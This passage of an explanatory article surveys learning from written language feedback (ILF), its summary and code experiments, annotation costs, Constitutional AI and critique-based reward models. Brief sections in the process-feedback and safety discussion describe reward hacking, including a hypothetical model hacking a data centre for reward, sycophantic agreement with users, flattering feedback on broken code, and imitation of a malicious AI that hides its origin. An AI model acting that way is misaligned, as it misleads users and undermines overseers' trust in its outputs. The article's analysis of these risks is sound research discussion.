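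The researchers then pooled the refinements from different rounds and finetuned the original GPT-3 on them all at once. This gave 48.9 percent with two rounds and 55.6 ± 1.9 percent with three, the only clear gain of the five. They suggest that finetuning in stages makes a model forget what it learned earlier, and that training on the pool avoids this. They acknowledge that this would explain the result for three rounds but not the one for two. With 100 comments per round, the experiment was probably too small to settle whether repetition helps.

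### The programming experiment

For code, Chen and colleagues used Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 tasks for beginning programmers. Each task has a description, a reference solution and three unit tests. The researchers showed the model one test to make the expected input and output clear, and kept the other two for checking.

They measured success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all the tests. If a model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

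$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the tasks. The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. For pass@1 the formula reduces to $c/n$, the share of programs that work. With 30 programs, 6 of them correct, pass@1 is 20 percent and pass@10 is about 93 percent. Pass@1 is the more useful number for someone who wants a single working answer.

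CodeGen-Mono wrote 30 programs for each task and failed every time on about a third of the tasks. For each of these tasks, annotators looked at up to ten of the failed programs, chose one that seemed easy to fix, wrote feedback on it and repaired it. The researchers discarded repairs that changed too much of the program. The experiment therefore covers mistakes that were easier to fix.

They trained the refinement model on 44 of these tasks. It then attempted 128 other tasks, using only the comments, and produced at least one working repair for 78 of them. They trained the final model on only those 78 programs.

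Chen and colleagues counted 122 comments in total, the sum of 44 and 78. This leaves out the 50 comments that people wrote but that did not lead to a working repair. With those included, the method used 172 comments and 44 human repairs.

### Scores on code

The researchers tested the final model on 100 other tasks, including ones that CodeGen-Mono could already solve. The journal version adds two rows of results for repairs that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote after seeing two examples in the prompt.

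| Training programs | Who wrote the comments | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | – | 22% | 63% |
| Annotators' repairs | – | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs by the trained refinement model (ILF) | Annotators | 36% | 68% |
| Repairs by GPT-3.5 | Annotators | 34% | 68% |
| Repairs by GPT-4 | Annotators | 32% | 65% |
| Repairs by FeedME, one example in the prompt | FeedME | 19% | 55% |
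| Repairs by FeedME, two examples in the prompt | FeedME | 25% | 59% |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points over the model without finetuning, a large gain from training on 78 short programs. The journal version's abstract reports a rise from 22 to 36 percent, using the model finetuned on MBPP's solutions as the baseline. This makes the gain look larger because finetuning on those solutions had slightly lowered the model's pass@1.

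The 3-point lead over the annotators' repairs is much less certain. The papers give no standard errors for these scores, and with 100 test tasks, chance results on a few of them could produce such a gap. As with summaries, the safer conclusion is that refinements were about as useful for training as human-written corrections.

The poor result for MBPP's solutions is odd, because the solutions are correct programs for the same tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that they are written in a style unfamiliar to CodeGen-Mono. More of the solutions than of the repairs had very high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The repairs were easier to learn from because they began as the model's own programs and changed only what was wrong. This matches the explanation for summaries. It also suggests that much of ILF's advantage comes from correcting the model's own work, regardless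 of who makes the correction or whether anyone writes a comment.

### Did the code model use the comments?

Before training a refinement model, the researchers gave CodeGen-Mono the failed programs and the comments on them, with one worked example in the prompt. It repaired few programs, with a pass@1 of 2.0 percent and a pass@10 of 13.8 percent. When they shuffled the comments so that each program came with a comment about another one, the scores fell to 0.4 and 4.0 percent. The model was therefore using the content of the comments and not just benefiting from a second attempt.

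Training on the 44 human repairs raised pass@1 to 19 percent and pass@10 to 47 percent. Chen and colleagues did not report a shuffled test for this stronger model, so it might have learned to fix common mistakes without using the comment. Its repairs succeeded less often as the number of bugs mentioned in the comment rose from one to five. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting long comments and giving the model one correction at a time.

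In the journal version, Chen and colleagues cite the scores with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that ILF works with different refinement models. All three models gave similar results. GPT-4 was a much stronger programmer than the small finetuned model, but its repairs were no better for training. If CodeGen-Mono learns best from programs that resemble its own, a stronger refinement model won't necessarily produce better training data.

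### Comments written by a model

FeedME's comments were much worse than the annotators'. Chen and colleagues inspected 50 from each source and found that the human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and FeedME's 1.1. FeedME generated comments that no correction was needed in 14 percent of cases, including "Great job!" for a broken program, and another 8 percent of its comments were irrelevant. Increasing the number of tasks with FeedME's comments from 50 to 200 improved the final model a little, but it still performed worse than ILF.

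This comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the comments, because FeedME also wrote the repairs. Its repairs were often correct even when its comments were wrong, so it may have been ignoring the comments and solving the tasks from scratch. Programs written that way would probably resemble CodeGen-Mono's own less than minimal repairs do. A fairer test would have given human and model-written comments to the same refinement model. The researchers expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

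## Can written feedback replace human comparisons?

So far, written feedback has mostly supplemented comparisons and rewards. In the main methods that followed ILF, models write the comments, and a score or a choice still determines which outputs are good.

The fullest case for replacing human comparisons with written feedback is in *Imitation learning from language feedback*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post listed on Korbak's profile. The post names Campos as a co-author of the two 2023 papers but not of the post itself. Its arguments may not all be Campos's, although some also appear in the joint papers and in Campos's thesis.

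### How much a comment tells the developer

A choice between two outputs gives a developer at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. In practice it gives less, because people disagree. When Scheurer and colleagues had 17 annotators compare summaries of the same ten posts, any two of them agreed 70 percent of the time on average. Suppose that one summary in each pair is truly better and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two annotators then agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which equals 0.7 when $e$ is about 0.18. The information in one choice is

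$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \approx 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

This figure is rough because some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste. A 20-token comment can contain far more information, though not all of it will be useful.

A choice can also be ambiguous. In the post's example, a model reaches a goal by running to the right. If people prefer this attempt, their choice doesn't show whether they liked that it reached the goal or that it ran right. The model may then learn to run right wherever the goal is, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In a written comment, people can name the goal.

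However, ILF's finetuning examples leave out the comment, so the ambiguity remains if the refined attempt also runs to the right. A refinement contains much more information than a choice, but so does any good example written by a person.

Comments also take longer to write. Scheurer and colleagues timed their annotators and left out times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes.

| Task | Average time in seconds |
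|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two summaries | 61.5 ± 5.3 |
| Commenting on a summary | 182.5 ± 6.3 |
| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 ± 6.1 |

Writing a comment on a summary took annotators three times as long as choosing between two summaries, and only 13 seconds less than writing a summary themselves. Each method used 5,000 samples, regardless of how long they took to collect. Since 5,000 comments take about 250 hours and 5,000 comparisons about 85, annotators could have made nearly 15,000 comparisons in the time the comments required. Best-of-64 sampling with a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons already beat ILF, and more comparisons would probably have widened the gap.

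In the post, the researchers acknowledge that their papers do not show that ILF is more sample-efficient (learns more from each piece of feedback) than training on comparisons. The abstract of the 2024 journal version does call ILF more sample-efficient, but relative to training on demonstrations.

Comments may save more time on longer tasks. The annotators' summaries averaged only 41 tokens, so commenting instead of writing a summary could save little time. Chen and colleagues assume that commenting on a program is often less work than repairing it, because a repair may require reorganising the code, reading documentation and running tests.

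### Comments on the model's process

The post also argues that comments can guide how a model works as well as what it produces. A person could comment on each step of a chain of reasoning, or on each stage of a research project. Training on outcomes alone rewards whatever earns a good rating, so a model might learn to repeat users' opinions back to them or, in the post's extreme example, hack a data centre to raise its own reward.

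The published experiments did not test feedback on intermediate steps, because annotators commented only on finished summaries and programs. The authors still call ILF process-based because refinements determine what the model learns at each training step. By that definition, finetuning on any human-written answer is process-based too. ILF also does not protect against flattery. If a user complains that an answer is too critical of their opinion, the refinement will be more agreeable, and ILF will train the model to write such answers.

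Feedback on individual steps doesn't have to be written. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset consists of people's ratings of steps in solutions to math problems, and developers can train a reward model on those ratings. Supervising the process may well be safer than supervising outcomes, but that isn't a reason to prefer written comments to scores.

### Is finetuning safer than maximising a reward?

RLHF trains a model to earn a high score, while ILF trains it to imitate good text. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether imitation is safer. The post claims only that ILF could be a viable alternative to RLHF if supervised finetuning proves safer than reinforcement learning. The researchers did not test this, and their summary experiments used best-of-64 sampling in place of RLHF.

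ILF also maximises a learned score when it picks a refinement. A reader of the post pointed out that pushing very hard for reward produces nonsense, and asked whether the same happens when pushing for the refinement that best incorporates the feedback. The pressure in the summary experiments was mild. Picking the best of $N$ samples changes the distribution of outputs by a KL divergence of at most

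$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Selection pressure, measured as log n − (n − 1)/n for the best of n samples, is 0.81 for ILF's five refinements and 3.17 for best-of-64. Generating more refinements per comment would increase the pressure. Repeating the cycle would also increase it, because each round builds on the last.

Scheurer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between GPT-3 and three finetuned copies. After one round, the copy trained on refinements had moved further from GPT-3 than those trained on human summaries or on FeedME's first summaries. The researchers had expected refinements to be closer to what GPT-3 would write anyway. Leo Gao and colleagues had found in 2022 that models trained on comparisons were more likely to learn undesirable behaviour the further they moved from the original model. It's unclear whether this applies to ILF, and the larger change may also partly explain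 its better summaries.

The post discusses another risk, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2023. A model that predicts text may come to predict what an AI would write, and a very capable one might then imitate a malicious AI. ILF is especially exposed to this because a model writes its training examples. The post suggests asking for refinements that look as human as possible and selecting those that seem most likely to be human-written. But a model would still have written them, and selection would favour text that hides this. The post takes this speculative danger seriously and does not claim to have solved it.

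### Why ILF was not a drop-in replacement

Campos and his co-authors state that ILF could not simply replace RLHF. A reward model learns people's preferences once and can then score any number of new outputs. In the summary experiments, a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons ranked 64 summaries for each of 698 test posts, almost 45,000 in all. A written comment applies to only one output, so further training with ILF requires more comments.

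The difference is smaller than it seems, because reward models also become less reliable on outputs unlike those they were trained on, and developers then need new comparisons. Developers can also train a model to supply the feedback, as Zhong and Misra did for agents that follow instructions. They had a large language model give feedback on written descriptions of an agent's actions, then trained a Language Feedback Model on that feedback to identify helpful actions for the agent to imitate.

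A harder problem is that people may be unable to judge the output at all. Chen and colleagues accept that this problem, known as scalable oversight, affects ILF as much as RLHF. They describe ILF as a weak version of scalable oversight because people can improve a model by evaluating its work, without doing the task themselves. But people have to find the fault to write a useful comment, while they only have to recognise the better output to make a comparison. On very hard tasks, they may therefore become unable to write useful comments while they can still compare outputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could help people write comments, which would work only if the assistants were reliable.

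### Constitutional AI

In late 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model writes the critiques. Scheurer and colleagues describe its first stage as ILF with model-written feedback. In this stage, a language model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The developers then show it a principle from a short written list, the constitution, and ask it to use the principle to criticise and rewrite its answer. After several rounds with different principles, they finetune a model on the rewritten answers.

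Constitutional AI doesn't need a new human comment on each output, because people write its principles only once. But the result depends on how well the model finds its own faults. When Bai and colleagues compared this method with asking directly for a rewrite, they found that critiques made small models' answers less harmful but made little difference for large models. The large-model result resembles the summary experiments, in which FeedME improved many summaries without a comment.

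In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle, and its choices helped train a preference model for reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI therefore replaced human comparisons about harm with a model's comparisons as well as its critiques, but people still made the comparisons about helpfulness.

### Campos's work on critiques for reward models

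At Cohere, Campos helped bring written criticism into the comparison-based method that ILF was meant to replace. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, addresses the concern that reward models learn superficial cues, such as length, instead of the reasons for people's choices. A language model writes a short critique of each answer, covering its helpfulness and correctness. The model is given one answer at a time and isn't told which one people preferred.

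The reward model then reads the prompt, the answer and the critique together. For a preferred answer $y_+$ with critique $c_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$ with critique $c_-$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+, c_+) - r(x, y_-, c_-) - m\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Apart from the critiques, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a margin $m$, which is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. The critiques are extra evidence, while people's choices remain the target. Once trained, the reward model needs a new critique for every answer it scores.

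Ye and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by one person. Annotators considered the preferred answer only slightly better in 86.6 percent of pairs. The researchers used critiques from six language models and built reward models from three starting models. Two were base models, which had no preference training. The third, Cohere's Command R, was also one of the six critics and had already been trained on a large amount of preference data. The main test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so guessing would rank 50 percent of pairs correctly. The table gives the percentage ranked correctly without critiques and then with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest critic.

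| Starting model | Ordinary chat | Trick questions | Safety | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, 7 billion parameters | 20 → 25 | 64 → 70 | 60 → 63 | 55 → 75 |
| Command base, 35 billion parameters | 25 → 38 | 69 → 80 | 60 → 69 | 72 → 85 |
| Command R, 35 billion parameters | 39 → 38 | 74 → 82 | 75 → 74 | 90 → 87 |

Critiques helped both base models in every category. Ye and colleagues report average gains of 16 points for Llama 2 and 14 for Command, although weighting their category scores by the number of prompts in each gives about 12 for both. Command R improved only on trick questions, and its accuracy on PandaLM, a second test set, fell from 63 to 51 percent. The smallest critic, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, wrote bad critiques that lowered the Llama-based reward model's reasoning score from 55 to 43.

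The researchers found that one good critique was about as useful for training a reward model as 40 ordinary comparisons. Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques were more accurate than any trained without critiques, even on 200,000 pairs. With critiques from Cohere's Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 without critiques, or 18 times as many. The advantage of Command R+'s critiques shrank as the training data grew and largely disappeared at 200,000 pairs.

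These ratios compare numbers of training pairs, but the critic also helps during the test by commenting on the answers the reward model ranks, so a strong critic may supply much of the judgement. To check this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score answers directly, and it did much worse than the reward models on reasoning and trick questions. But its accuracy on reasoning was 7 percent, far below guessing, probably because it often gave both answers the same score and the researchers counted ties as errors. Making the critic pick one of the two answers would have been a better test.

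The small training set also made the baselines weak. With 5,000 pairs, all three reward models ranked ordinary chat answers worse than chance. With 10,000 pairs, accuracy on these answers rose to about 91 percent. Ye and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a language model, so they don't know whether better rankings would lead to better answers.

### Comments in reinforcement learning

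In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine comments with rewards in another way. A model attempts a task, a judge writes a critique, and the model tries again. Each attempt receives a numerical reward. As in ILF, training has to improve the first attempt, because users will not provide critiques once the model is in use.

Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts did not achieve this. The model became better at using critiques, but its first attempts barely improved. Song and colleagues therefore train the model to produce its second attempt straight away, a method they call self-distillation. Using $y_1$ for the second attempt and $\bar{R}_0$ for the average reward of several first attempts at the same task, each training step follows

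$$\big(R(x,y_1) - \bar{R}_0\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1\mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y_1\mid x)$ is the change in the model's parameters that makes $y_1$ more probable. If a quarter of first attempts succeed, a correct second attempt has a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25. The model learns to avoid failed revisions as well as imitate successful ones.

ILF with a right-or-wrong score is the special case without $\bar{R}_0$. Correct revisions then have a weight of 1 and incorrect ones 0, so the model learns nothing from failures. Song and colleagues found that this version performed worse than methods that subtract an average.

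The choice of average also matters. Many methods use the average reward of the second attempts, but this cancels the training signal whenever all of them succeed. If critiques raise the success rate to 95 percent and the model makes eight second attempts, all eight succeed about two thirds of the time. Comparing with first attempts avoids this, because the model keeps learning until it succeeds without critiques.

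The model writes $y_1$ after seeing a critique, but ILF trains it to write $y_1$ without one. An exact method would correct for this by weighting each example by the probability of $y_1$ without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. ILF leaves this correction out. The weight is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so if each token were 1 percent less likely without the critique, a 500-token answer would have a weight of about 0.007. Song and colleagues found that such extreme weights made training unstable, and they got better results without the correction. Omitting it may therefore be sensible in practice, even though the mathematical justification is weak.

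Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique itself. The model therefore trains directly on the reasons in a comment, whereas ILF uses them only to produce a better example. After release, the model can also critique and revise its own answers without outside help. On reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, both methods outperformed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on rewards alone.
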